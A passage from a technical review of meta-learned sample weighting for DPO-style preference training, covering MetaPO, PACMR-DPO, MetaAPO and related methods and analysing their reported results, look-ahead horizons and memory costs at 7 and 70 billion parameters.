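G·g_i = β² · σ(−u_i) · average over meta-pairs j of [σ(−u_j) d_i·d_j]

Because of the factor σ(−u_i), training pairs that the policy ranks wrongly influence φ most, whether their weights rise or fall. Wrongly ranked meta-pairs likewise dominate G through the factor σ(−u_j), and these often include mislabelled pairs. If the meta-set's labels flip at random at a rate ε, a meta-pair's average factor falls from σ(−u) to σ(−u) − ε, as in cDPO. This average is negative at large margins, where the meta-set works against preferences that the policy has learned correctly.

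### A two-pair example

Suppose a policy has only two parameters, the learning rate is 0.1 and a batch holds two pairs, each with a weight of 1. After the trial step, the gradient of the outer loss is G = (2, 1). The table shows what happens if each weight can change freely with a step size of 1.

| Pair | Gradient g | G·g | ∂M/∂w | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 7 | −0.35 | 1.35 |
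| B | (−2, 1) | −3 | +0.15 | 0.85 |

With equal weights, the step moves the parameters by −0.05 × (1, 2) and lowers the outer loss by about 0.20. The new weights change the step to −0.05 × (2.35, 2.20), which lowers the outer loss by about 0.35.

In practice, the pairs share φ, so their weights cannot move independently, and the learned weights can distinguish pairs only by their features. If A and B had identical features, they would get the same weight. Their dot products add up to 4, so that weight would rise to 1.2, and pair B would gain influence even though it does harm.

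### MetaPO: weights from a pair's training history

Most fixed rules use only the policy's current view of a pair. Li, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Temporally-Aware Sample Weights for Preference Optimization*, argue that its history matters too. Suppose the policy gives two labels a probability of 0.8, but it has done so steadily for one pair and has swung between 0.2 and 0.9 for the other. The swings may be a sign of a wrong or arbitrary label. Their method, MetaPO, tracks three quantities for each pair:

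- the reward margin u
- volatility, the standard deviation of the pair's margins so far
- reference deviation, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model on the pair's prompt

Each quantity also has a running average, equal to 0.9 times the old average plus 0.1 times the new value, which makes six features. The weight is

w = log(1 + e^z), where z = c·s + b

MetaPO has seven learned parameters, the six coefficients in c and the offset b. Since w is always positive, MetaPO can shrink a pair's update but cannot reverse it. The reference deviation depends only on the prompt, so swapping the preferred and rejected responses does not change it.

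The meta-set is a held-out 3% of the training data. The outer loss is the DPO loss on these pairs minus 0.1 times the average margin of the pairs the policy ranks correctly. The second term rewards larger margins without limit, and above a margin of about 2.2 it outweighs the DPO term. MetaPO updates φ every 100 steps, differentiating through only the latest policy step. Li and colleagues put the extra peak memory at about 5% or less.

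The experiments compare MetaPO with DPO and with FocalPO, which uses a fixed rule that slightly favours correctly ranked pairs. The results are win rates averaged over three runs.

| | AlpacaEval 2: length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2: raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 20.6% | 18.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B, FocalPO | 23.9% | 20.4% | 17.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MetaPO | 25.3% | 22.8% | 18.5% |
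| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, FocalPO | 54.7% | 49.8% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, MetaPO | 56.9% | 51.6% | 36.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, DPO | 55.8% | 52.3% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, FocalPO | 58.6% | 54.2% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, MetaPO | 60.4% | 55.9% | 45.1% |

MetaPO came first in every column, beating FocalPO by 1.3 to 2.4 points. In a small safety test, the model refused nearly the same number of harmful prompts after MetaPO (180 of 200) as after DPO (179).

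MetaPO's lead over FocalPO did not grow consistently with model size. On Arena-Hard, it was 1.4 points at 7 billion parameters, 1.6 at 8 billion and 1.3 at 70 billion. Li and colleagues conclude that the gains increase with scale, and MetaPO's lead over plain DPO did grow, from 2.1 to 3.9 points, but so did FocalPO's, from 0.7 to 2.6. The 7-billion-parameter model also belongs to a different family from the other two and was trained on different pairs. A larger dataset did not widen the gap between MetaPO and FocalPO either. It was 1.7 points on UltraFeedback and 1.6 on HH, which has about 2.5 times as many pairs.

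The claim that MetaPO tolerates noise in the meta-set is also too strong. With Llama-3-8B, flipping 10% of the meta-set's labels lowered the raw win rate from 51.6% to 50.9%, and flipping 20% lowered it to 49.8%. At 20%, MetaPO still beat DPO but only matched FocalPO, which uses a fixed rule and needs no meta-set. The original meta-set was not clean either, because its labels came from the same source as the training labels and share any bias in them.

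### Where MetaPO's gain comes from

The ablations, all with Llama-3-8B, point to the features rather than the size of the weighting function.

| Version of MetaPO | AlpacaEval 2: raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All six features | 51.6% | 36.2% |
| No margin features | 49.2% | 33.8% |
| No volatility features | 48.7% | 33.1% |
| No reference features | 50.4% | 35.3% |
| Current values only | 48.1% | 32.6% |

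Without the running averages, MetaPO fell below FocalPO on both benchmarks and slightly below DPO on Arena-Hard, so learning the weights did not help by itself. A neural network with 225 parameters scored 51.7%, no better than the linear function. Adding skewness, kurtosis or gradient norms to the features made almost no difference. Removing the margin term from the outer loss lowered the score by 1.3 points. A meta-set of 500 pairs gave 50.3%, and the score levelled off at about 2,000 pairs.

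The importance of history is surprising because MetaPO collects so little of it. The main runs last three epochs, so the loop visits each pair three times. If a running average starts at zero, the values from those three visits make up only 27% of its weight. If it starts at the first value, 81% of its weight still comes from the first visit. The volatility formula gives zero for every pair at its first visit. One of the paper's case studies follows a pair at steps 100, 300 and 500, as its weight rises from 0.31 to 0.73. But an epoch takes about 2,000 steps, so the published loop would visit that pair at most once between steps 100 and 500.

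φ may also be updated too few times to move far from its starting values. A run of 5,700 steps updates it only 57 times, with a learning rate of 0.0001. An optimiser such as Adam, which moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each update, would change a coefficient by about 0.006 in total. Li and colleagues plot the learned coefficients on a scale from −0.4 to 0.4, so either the rule comes mostly from the starting values or the effective steps were much larger. Updating φ every 500 steps, or about 11 times in all, still gave 50.8%. A run with φ frozen at its starting values would show how much the meta-gradient contributes, but the ablations do not include one.

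The learned weights behave as intended on the groups that Li and colleagues examined. The average weight was 0.93 for pairs that the policy ranked correctly and steadily, 0.48 for correctly ranked but volatile pairs, and 0.09 for persistently misranked pairs. They contrast these with FocalPO weights of 0.82, 0.84 and 0.16 for the same groups. Those weights imply a γ near 1, whereas FocalPO's published γ of 0.05 would give even a pair with p = 0.2 a weight of 0.92. MetaPO also reduced gradient variance by 29%, but multiplying every pair's weight by 0.84 would do the same.

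In another case study, the label for "What is the capital of France?" marks a flowery paragraph as better than the plain answer "Paris". The reference model prefers the plain answer, and MetaPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.27. The low weight is sensible here, but correct labels that contradict the reference model can also lose weight, as they can under fixed rules.

### Combining several signs of a wrong label

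A method can also learn how to combine signals that other methods use separately. Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself*, give their weighting network three:

- the difference in log perplexity that PerpCorrect uses on its own
- the pair's DPO loss
- the policy's uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its next-token predictions

After a trial step, the method measures the outer loss on a small meta-set with clean labels. Using clean labels avoids MetaPO's dependence on held-out labels from the same source as the training labels, but someone has to check the pairs in the meta-set.

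With Llama-2-7B on an easier version of HH and 30% of the training labels flipped, the combined method reached a preference accuracy of 97.1%. Using one signal at a time, it reached 95.8% with perplexity, 88.4% with the loss and 84.7% with uncertainty. *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* describes the combination as essential, but here it added only 1.3 points to perplexity alone, though this cut errors by nearly a third, from 4.2% to 2.9%. In an analysis of the learned weights, perplexity had about three times the influence of the loss and four times that of uncertainty.

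The method also ran on 10.8 million StackExchange pairs, with compute growing only in proportion to the data. This version of HH is not a demanding test, however, since plain DPO trained on unflipped labels also ranks almost all the held-out pairs correctly.

### PACMR-DPO: what clean labels could achieve

Qu and colleagues prove what a clean meta-set could achieve under ideal conditions. For two given responses, let w⁺ be the weight when the recorded label favours the first and w⁻ the weight when it favours the second. As before, q is the share of recorded labels for the first response, and η is the share that careful labellers would give it. The best margin under weighted DPO is

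u = log [q / (1 − q)] + log (w⁺ / w⁻)

An outer DPO loss on clean labels is lowest at u = log [η / (1 − η)]. The best weights must therefore satisfy

w⁺ / w⁻ = [η / (1 − η)] · [(1 − q) / q]

In the running example, with η = 0.9 and q = 0.74, labels for the better response need about 3.2 times the weight of labels for the worse one to restore the margin from 1.05 to 2.20. For the judge who favours long responses (η = 0.6, q = 0.42), a ratio of 2.1 would undo the reversal.

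The theorem assumes unlimited data, clean labels in the outer loss, and weights and margins that can take any value for each pair. It describes the best solution to the bilevel problem but does not show that a one-step loop will find it.

Their method, PACMR-DPO, computes the weight as σ(a·u + b). A small network sets a and b from the pair's margin and the sum of its two implicit rewards. Training starts with a = 1 and b = 0, so the initial weight is σ(u), in effect that of Dr. DPO at its default setting. If b stays at zero and a has the same value for both labels, the best margin is

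u = log [q / (1 − q)] / (1 − a)

In the example, a slope of about 0.52 recovers the correct margin of 2.20. At a slope of 1, the margin has no limit, as with Dr. DPO. The right slope depends on the noise rate and the strength of the preference, so it is useful for the network to learn it.

### An outer loss without labels

PACMR-DPO draws its outer data from the noisy training set, because clean labels are expensive to collect. It translates each prompt from English to Chinese and back, leaving the responses unchanged. The trial policy ranks the two responses under the original prompt, and if it gives either order a probability of at least 0.6, that order becomes a pseudo-label. The outer loss is the DPO loss on the pseudo-label under the back-translated prompt.

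This objective rewards consistency rather than correctness, so the theorem no longer applies. A policy that always favours the longer response would have a very low outer loss once its margins were large. G favours larger margins in whichever order the policy already prefers, so the meta-gradient gives more weight to training pairs that agree with the policy. This can work when the policy is mostly right, but it can also reinforce a systematic error.

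Qu and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels with policies trained on the original labels, before any artificial flips. At a threshold of 0.6, the method kept 71% of TL;DR pairs and 56% of HH pairs, and the pseudo-labels matched the dataset's labels for 83% and 76% of these, respectively. Translation changed the preferred response in fewer than 6% of the retained pairs. A policy learning from flipped labels would probably produce worse pseudo-labels.

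They trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA adapters for one epoch, updating φ every 10 steps, and estimated the dot products G·g_i from two extra forward passes to save memory. GPT-5.1 compared each model's responses with plain DPO's on 800 prompts. The table also includes a fixed σ(u) weight and a version of the method with an outer DPO loss on a clean meta-set. Ties count as neither wins nor losses, so a model with a win rate below 50% can still win more often than it loses.

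| Wins against DPO | TL;DR, 20% flipped | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% flipped | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACMR-DPO | 61.6% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| Fixed σ(u) weight | 55.0% | 61.5% | 49.4% | 62.6% | 63.9% | 37.5% |
| Clean meta-set | 52.8% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 58.9% | 73.4% | 39.0% |

PACMR-DPO's win rate was about 12 points higher than the fixed weight's on TL;DR at 40% noise and 10 points higher on HH at 30%. In three of the other four settings, the difference was about 3 points or less. All the results come from a single random seed. In some settings, the confidence threshold mattered as much as the choice of method. On TL;DR at 20% noise, PACMR-DPO's win rate fell to 54.6% with a threshold of 0.55 and to 50.9% with 0.70. The team chose 0.60 after comparing win rates in these same settings, which probably inflates the method's reported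 win rates.

Consistency did about as well as clean labels, which is encouraging, but the clean meta-sets were weak. They had only 256 pairs for TL;DR and 512 for HH, and MetaPO lost more than a point when its meta-set shrank from 2,000 pairs to 500. The labels were also not perfectly clean, because three language models checked them and the team reversed a label only when all three judged it wrong.

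The average learned weights show how well the method separated flipped labels from the rest.

| | Unflipped pairs | Flipped pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% flipped | 0.715 | 0.331 | 0.384 |
| TL;DR, 30% flipped | 0.687 | 0.391 | 0.296 |
| TL;DR, 40% flipped | 0.565 | 0.413 | 0.152 |
| HH, 20% flipped | 0.535 | 0.386 | 0.149 |
| HH, 30% flipped | 0.542 | 0.402 | 0.141 |
| HH, 40% flipped | 0.519 | 0.498 | 0.021 |

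On HH at 40% noise, the method gave flipped pairs 96% of the weight of unflipped ones, so it had almost stopped distinguishing them. It still won 40.6% of comparisons with DPO and lost about 17%. Better detection of wrong labels can explain little of that lead. A weight that varies with the margin also changes training on correct labels, which may have reduced overfitting or kept the policy closer to the reference model.

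### MetaAPO: deciding where to collect new responses

Weights can also guide the collection of new data. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, give each existing pair a weight w between 0 and 1, which a two-layer network computes from the pair's DPO loss. With probability 1 − w, the current policy writes eight new responses to the prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst of them as a new pair. The policy then trains on

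w · (loss on the existing pair) + (1 − w) · (loss on the new pair)

Prompts without new responses drop out of that round of training. An existing pair's average influence is therefore proportional to its weight, w, times its chance of selection, 1 − w. This product is highest at w = 0.5. Pairs that the policy already ranks confidently are rarely selected. When a pair has a low w, most of the training signal comes from the new responses.

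MetaAPO does not use a meta-gradient in the sense derived above. Every eight steps, it freezes the policy and adjusts φ to lower the same mixed loss on recent training pairs. This moves weight towards whichever pair, existing or new, has the lower loss. If the existing pair has a margin of −1 and the new one a margin of 0.5, their losses are 1.31 and 0.47, so w falls. The update does not measure whether training on either pair improves the policy on other data. It also avoids the computation needed to differentiate through a policy step.

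With Llama-3.1-8B, MetaAPO had a length-controlled win rate of 43.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.0% for online DPO and 25.2% for ordinary DPO. It collected new responses for only 58% of prompts and took about half as long as online DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, it beat online DPO by only 1 point on AlpacaEval 2 but by 4.7 points on Arena-Hard.

Yang and colleagues also ran a test that is missing for MetaPO, in which they froze the trained weighting network and used it to train a new policy. The length-controlled win rate fell from 43.2% to 40.0%. A hand-written sigmoid of the loss scored 40.5%, and equal weights of one half on both losses scored 37.7%. In this setting, the frozen network and the sigmoid both beat equal weights, but scored about 3 points below the network that kept adapting.

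### Searching for a whole loss

Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) took the more ambitious approach of learning the loss itself. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, they described a broad family of losses that includes DPO, with small neural networks setting each loss's shape. They searched this family with an evolutionary algorithm, without differentiating through training. At each step, they drew 128 random changes to the loss's parameters, added and subtracted each one, and trained a separate agent with each of the 256 resulting losses. They then moved the parameters towards the changes whose agents earned the most reward.

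This many training runs are feasible only for small models. Alfano and colleagues used a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn from 1,280 pairs of recorded movements how to walk without one of its legs. An agent trained directly on this task earned a reward of 3,900.

| Average reward | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| SFT on the chosen movements | 3,287 | 2,733 | 2,049 |
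| Loss found with 30% of labels flipped | 3,931 | 3,834 | 3,417 |

The loss found under heavy noise weights pairs in the opposite way to DPO. When the agent ranks a pair wrongly, the comparison contributes almost nothing and most of the update comes from an SFT term. The update grows as the chosen movement's lead over the rejected one increases. Dr. DPO and ROPO are based on the same idea, which the search found independently.

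The discovered losses did not transfer well to language models. Those with the most flexible shapes performed poorly, and the less flexible ones did about as well as an existing method they resembled. Alfano and colleagues suspect the flexible losses overfitted to the robot task, where the pairs cover most of what can happen. The networks had also learned sensible shapes only for the narrow range of log-probabilities in that task.

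They then used these findings to design a loss by hand, which did better than the one the search produced. It starts as SFT and gradually switches to a SimPO-like comparison. In three tests on AlpacaEval, its raw win rate was 1.5 to 8.8 points above DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was only about 1 point higher in two of them and 2 points lower in the third.

### The short horizon of one-step look-ahead

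Evolution evaluates a loss using the agent at the end of training, whereas the meta-gradients above evaluate a weight using a single step. *Less is More* (Das, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how single-step evaluation can go wrong, using an example with one parameter θ and two sources of training data. The first source pulls θ towards 0 and the second towards 1. The outer loss is lowest at 0, so the first source should get all the weight.

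Suppose θ starts at −10. The gradients are −10 for the first source, −11 for the second and about −10 for the outer loss, so the dot products are roughly 100 and 110. Both sources move θ in the right direction, but the second moves it further. The weights must add up to one, so the second source's weight rises and the first's falls. Das and colleagues prove that if θ starts far enough away, one-step look-ahead drives the first source's weight to 0 instead of 1. The weight comes close to 1 if the number of look-ahead steps grows with the logarithm of the starting distance.

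A longer look-ahead has to track how a weight affects the parameters over several steps. If v_t is the effect of weight w_i on θ after t steps, then

v_t = (I − αH) v_(t−1) − α g_i

where I is the identity matrix, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss, and g_i is the latest gradient. Each step adds a new contribution and shrinks the old ones, most strongly in directions where the loss curves steeply. If training continues until the policy converges, G·H⁻¹g_i takes the place of G·g_i. In the two-pair example, suppose the gradients stay the same and the curvature is 8 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. Pair B's score then changes from −3 to −4/8 + 1 = 0.5, so the pair that lost weight under one-step look-ahead would now gain it.

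Das and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total of N training steps, the best horizon grows as log N with exact gradients and as √(N log N) with gradients from random batches. For 6,000 steps, √(N log N) is about 230, but the best horizon is that figure multiplied by an unknown constant. MetaPO has a horizon of one step, because its updates are 100 steps apart but its meta-gradient covers only the last of those steps.

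They also trained a small image classifier on plain, rotated and mislabelled handwritten digits, and used rotated digits as the validation data. Moderate horizons put the most weight on the rotated digits and gave the lowest validation loss. A horizon of one step did poorly, and very long horizons allowed too few updates to the weights.

The proofs require strongly convex losses, which language models do not have, and the weights apply to whole data sources instead of single pairs. In DPO, pairs that teach a rare or slowly learned distinction are the most likely to be harmed, since one step on them barely changes the outer loss. Das and colleagues also cite earlier findings that short horizons can lead a meta-learner to lower learning rates, which reduces short-term noise but slows learning. MetaPO and PACMR-DPO could slow learning in the same way by lowering all their weights, because neither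 fixes the average weight.

Das and colleagues' practical algorithm replaces H with a multiple of the identity matrix, so v_t becomes a sum of past gradients that gives older ones less weight. The algorithm stores one sum for each data source. A version for MetaPO would need one for each of its seven parameters, each as large as the policy's trainable parameters. This is feasible with LoRA adapters but takes a very large amount of memory when the whole model is trainable.

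## Memory needed at 7 and 70 billion parameters

Learned weights for preference pairs are useful only if a developer has enough memory to compute the meta-gradient. The amount of memory the meta-gradient adds depends mostly on how many parameters training updates. Even without it, ordinary DPO takes almost nine times as much memory with full training as with LoRA.

### The budget for standard DPO

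Full training updates every parameter. Mixed-precision training computes with 16-bit numbers but also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits. The Adam optimiser stores two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. DPO also needs memory for the frozen reference model.

| Item | Bytes per parameter | 7 billion | 70 billion |
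|---|---|---|---|
| Policy weights, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| Policy weights, 32-bit copy | 4 | 28 GB | 280 GB |
| Adam's averages, 32-bit | 8 | 56 GB | 560 GB |
| Reference model, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| Total | 18 | 126 GB | 1,260 GB |

Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses. They grow with the number and length of the responses. Most developers limit them with gradient checkpointing, which stores only the input to each layer and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. In a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers each store 4,096 numbers per token, which takes 0.26 MB per token. With 70 billion parameters, 80 layers each store 8,192 numbers, which takes 1.3 MB per token. For a pair of 1,000-token sequences, the stored inputs take 0.5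 GB in the smaller model and 2.6 GB in the larger one. The scores for every token in a 128,000-token vocabulary can add another 1 GB.

### What LoRA, sharding and reference-free losses save

With LoRA, only the adapters need gradients, 32-bit copies and Adam's averages. Rank-16 adapters on all the large matrices in the layers have about 40 million parameters in the 7-billion-parameter model and 207 million in the 70-billion-parameter one. At 16 bytes per parameter, the adapters take 0.6 GB and 3.3 GB. The frozen weights take 14 GB and 140 GB, and they can also serve as the reference model when the adapters are switched off. The total before activations is 14.6 GB for the smaller model and 143 GB for the larger one.

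In full training, developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance and then remove the model from memory. This saves 14 GB at 7 billion parameters and 140 GB at 70 billion, a ninth of the memory budget. Storing two log-probabilities for each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 pairs takes half a megabyte. Reference-free losses such as SimPO save the same amount of memory and also avoid the pass over the dataset that computes these log-probabilities. With LoRA, neither option saves memory on weights if the policy and the reference model already share them.

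Sharding splits the weights, gradients and optimiser states across several accelerator cards. ZeRO-3, the most thorough common version, gathers each layer's weights on every card just before they are needed. Total memory stays the same, but on eight cards full DPO takes about 16 GB per card at 7 billion parameters and 158 GB at 70 billion. Eight 48 GB cards therefore have room for full training of the smaller model, but the larger one would need at least 27. The alternative, offloading, moves some of the data to the computer's main memory and slows training.

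### What MetaPO measured

Li and colleagues measured memory use for MetaPO, which learns its seven weighting parameters through a single policy step.

| | DPO, peak | MetaPO, peak | Increase in peak | Increase in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 38.2 GB | 40.1 GB | 1.9 GB (5.0%) | 1.3 GB |
| 70 billion parameters | 176.3 GB | 181.7 GB | 5.4 GB (3.1%) | 2.5 GB |

They attribute the increase mainly to the meta-update, which happens once every 100 steps. But an extra 1.9 GB on one step in 100 would raise the average by only 0.02 GB, or by 0.1 GB if meta-updates took up a twentieth of the training time. Most of the 1.3 GB must therefore stay in memory between meta-updates. The pairs' training histories are too small to account for it. They take 40 bytes per pair, which is 2.4 MB for UltraFeedback and 6.1 MB for HH, and even 10 million pairs would need only 381 MB. One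 possible cause is that the software keeps memory reserved after a meta-update.

Training Llama-3-8B took 6.3 hours with MetaPO, 5% longer than the 6.0 hours implied for DPO. Updating φ every 10 steps instead of every 100 raised the extra time to 13.3%, and updating it every 500 steps added no measurable time. These timings are rough, because they imply that one meta-update takes 19 seconds when φ is updated every 100 steps but 5 seconds when it is updated every 10, a gap too large for rounding to explain.

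Li and colleagues' algorithm computes the outer loss on the meta-set but, given the 5% figure, the program probably draws only a small sample of it each time. At 5%, each meta-update can use about as much computation as five ordinary steps. The run's length implies batches of about 32 pairs, so using all 1,830 pairs in this experiment's meta-set would take about as long as 57 ordinary steps.

### Which set-ups fit these figures

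Li and colleagues ran all their experiments with ZeRO-3 on eight 48 GB cards (384 GB in total). They do not say whether they used LoRA or offloading, or whether the peaks are totals or per-card figures. The 176.3 GB peak cannot be a per-card figure, since each card had only 48 GB. If both peaks are totals, they are far below the 126 GB and 1,260 GB that full training needs.

The larger model has 63 billion more parameters, and its DPO peak was 138 GB higher. That is 2.2 bytes per additional parameter, just above the 2 bytes needed for a single 16-bit copy of the weights. The next table compares possible set-ups with the reported peaks. It is inferred from the budget, assumes that both peaks are totals, and leaves out activations.

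| Set-up | 7 billion | 70 billion | Fits within the reported peak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training, nothing offloaded | 126 GB | 1,260 GB | Neither |
| Full training, 32-bit weights and Adam's averages offloaded | 42 GB | 420 GB | Neither |
| Full training, everything offloaded except the 16-bit policy weights | 14 GB | 140 GB | Both |
| LoRA with a separate reference model | 28.6 GB | 283 GB | 7 billion only |
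| LoRA with shared frozen weights | 14.6 GB | 143 GB | Both |

LoRA with shared weights is the simplest explanation. At 70 billion parameters, it would leave about 33 GB for activations and working space, or 4 GB per card, which is tight but workable for short responses. Full training with offloading is also possible, but it would need about 1.1 TB of main memory for the larger model. In either case, the reference model must remain available because MetaPO uses the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model as a feature. Computing this divergence requires the reference model's full probability distribution, so storing two log-probabilities per pair is not enough.

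The extra memory also suggests that the reported runs trained adapters rather than all the weights. The meta-gradient requires G, the gradient of the outer loss, which has one number for every trainable parameter. In full training, G would take 14 GB for the smaller model and 140 GB for the larger one at 16-bit precision, far more than the reported increases of 1.9 GB and 5.4 GB. With rank-16 adapters, G would take only 0.16 GB or 0.83 GB even at 32-bit precision, so several vectors of that size would fit within the increases.

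The 38.2 GB reported for the 7-billion-parameter model could instead be the peak on one card. That would be consistent with full training, with 16 GB for the sharded budget and 22 GB for activations. One 16-bit vector split across eight cards would then add 1.75 GB per card, close to the reported 1.9 GB. But the 70-billion-parameter result would still need a different set-up or a different way of counting.

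The measurements therefore do not show that learned weights add only 3% to 5% to the memory for full training, least of all at 70 billion parameters. A simple implementation that keeps G and a trial copy of the weights in 16 bits would add 4 bytes per parameter, or 22% of the budget. That is 28 GB at 7 billion parameters and 280 GB at 70 billion. A more careful implementation could add much less by storing G in the space that normally holds the training gradients and restoring the weights from the 32-bit copy after the trial step.

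### Why naive differentiation stores a second-order graph

In ordinary training, the backward pass uses each layer's activations once and then frees them. The simplest meta-gradient program has to keep them longer. It computes the training gradient, takes the trial step, measures the outer loss and differentiates that loss with respect to φ. Because the outer loss depends on φ through the training gradient, the software must also differentiate the training step's backward pass. It therefore stores the activations and the backward pass's intermediate results, together called a second-order graph, until it has differentiated the outer loss. *META-LORA* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) estimates that differentiating a gradient this way takes two to three times as much memory as computing it.

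Most of this work is unnecessary for a one-step look-ahead. The trial step is linear in the pair weights, so the meta-gradient contains no second derivative of the loss. It requires only the dot product G·g_i of the outer gradient G with each pair's gradient g_i. This is a directional derivative, the rate at which the pair's loss changes as the parameters move along G.

The program can find these rates without storing the separate gradients g_i. In full training at 7 billion parameters, the gradients for a batch of 32 pairs would take 448 GB, while the directional derivatives are only 32 numbers. This method works only if the program treats the pair's features as constants and calculates only one training step ahead. Over more steps, each step changes the gradients of later ones, so the program needs second derivatives again.

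### Central differences

Qu and colleagues estimate the directional derivative in PACMR-DPO by moving the parameters a small distance both ways along G and comparing the pair's losses:

G·g_i ≈ [L_i(θ + hG) − L_i(θ − hG)] / (2h)

Here L_i is the pair's DPO loss and h is a small number, 0.003 in the paper's experiments. Suppose a pair has a margin of 0.5 that rises at a rate of 2 as θ moves along G. The two losses are 0.47182 and 0.47635, so the estimate is −0.755, which matches the exact value to three digits.

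The weakness of this method is its sensitivity to rounding errors. In the example, an error of 0.001 in each loss could shift the estimate by 0.33, because the formula divides by 0.006. Qu and colleagues trained in 16-bit precision, where errors of this size are plausible. They clip the estimates with a limit of 10, which removes extreme values but does not correct smaller errors.

Each central difference takes two extra forward passes over the training batch and no backward pass. The naive method holds the second-order graph of the training batch and the ordinary graph of the outer loss in memory at the same time. With central differences, the program can free one ordinary graph before it builds the next, so peak memory depends on the larger of the two, plus G.

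Qu and colleagues give formulas for this saving rather than measurements in gigabytes, but their hardware puts an upper limit on the memory used. They trained Llama-2-7B with rank-16 adapters on four 24 GB consumer graphics cards, using ZeRO-3, gradient checkpointing and sequences of up to 768 tokens. The cards' combined 96 GB is less than full DPO needs even before counting activations. This is clear evidence that meta-weighted DPO is practical at 7 billion parameters with LoRA.

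The two extra forward passes are only a small part of the added computation. Suppose a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, and ignore the reference model and checkpointing. An ordinary step on 32 pairs then costs 3 units. Qu and colleagues use 64 pairs for the outer loss, so a meta-update costs up to 13 units:

- 3 for the trial step
- 2 for the pseudo-labels
- up to 6 for the outer loss and its gradient
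- 2 for the central differences

With a meta-update every 10 steps, as in their experiments, training would take up to 43% longer. At MetaPO's interval of 100 steps, it would take about 4% longer, close to the 5% that Li and colleagues measured. Updating φ less often saves time but does not lower peak memory, because each meta-update still needs the same amount.

### MixFlow-MG: forward-mode differentiation

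Forward-mode differentiation finds a directional derivative without the rounding problem of central differences. As the program calculates each layer's output, it also calculates how fast that output changes along the direction G. The pass produces both the loss and its rate of change along G, and the program doesn't need to store activations for a backward pass.

*Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the harder problem of differentiating through several training steps. Standard software runs one backward pass through another, which multiplies the matrix of second derivatives by a vector on the left. Because the matrix is symmetric, multiplying by the vector on the right gives the same numbers, and the program can do this by running forward-mode differentiation over the ordinary backward pass. The method, MixFlow-MG,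 still computes the exact meta-gradient and requires changes to only a few lines of code.

MixFlow-MG saves more memory in deeper models. Even with gradient checkpointing, the standard method stores data for every layer, while MixFlow-MG can reuse the space for a single layer. Kemaev and colleagues tested it on three tasks, including learning a weight for each training example, with language models of 57 to 306 million parameters. In 80% of the configurations, it cut the memory they measured by about three quarters, and the largest cuts exceeded 90%. Training steps were also faster, by a median of 12%.

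In a further test on models of up to 16 billion parameters, MixFlow-MG's memory saving levelled off at about tenfold on graphics cards and 23- to 25-fold on Google's TPUs. Above 1 billion parameters, however, the standard method would have needed more than ten times the available memory, so the ratios at that scale compare MixFlow-MG with a method that could not have run.

These ratios also cover only what Kemaev and colleagues call dynamic memory, which is mainly activations. They leave out the weights, the optimiser states and the copies saved at each step, although the paper's conclusion describes a tenfold cut in total memory. Suppose the activations for a meta-update take 40 GB at 7 billion parameters. Cutting them to 4 GB would lower the total for full DPO by 22%, from 166 GB to 130 GB. With LoRA, the total would fall by 66%, from about 55 GB to 19 GB.

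The saved copies matter most for a longer look-ahead, because the program has to keep the parameters and Adam's averages from every step it will differentiate through. At 12 bytes per trainable parameter, each step takes 84 GB for full training at 7 billion parameters, or about 0.5 GB for rank-16 adapters. Das and colleagues' formula gives a look-ahead of roughly 230 steps for a run of 6,000 steps, which would take 110 GB with adapters and 19 TB without them. MixFlow-MG does not remove the need to store these copies.

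### Meta-LoRA: comparing gradients without storing them

Another way to find G·g_i uses the structure of the gradients. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the layer's input z and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients, one from a held-out example and one from a training example, is

(z_held-out · z_training) × (g_held-out · g_training)

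For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 2) and (3, 1) and the output gradients are (2, 0) and (1, 1). The dot product of the inputs is 5 and that of the output gradients is 2, so the result is 5 × 2 = 10. Computing both gradient matrices in full, multiplying their matching entries and adding the products also gives 10. For a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008, using the dot products requires about 15,000 numbers per example instead of 45 million.

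Meta-LoRA, the method of Li, Zou and colleagues, shrinks the vectors further by taking them only from the narrow middle of each LoRA adapter, where they have 32 entries. The comparison is approximate because these two short vectors do not determine the full gradient of either adapter matrix. The gradient of a response with many tokens is a sum of such products, so an exact comparison has to match every token of one text with every token of the other. Meta-LoRA then sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to sum to one, so a training example that would raise the held-out loss has no influence on that step.

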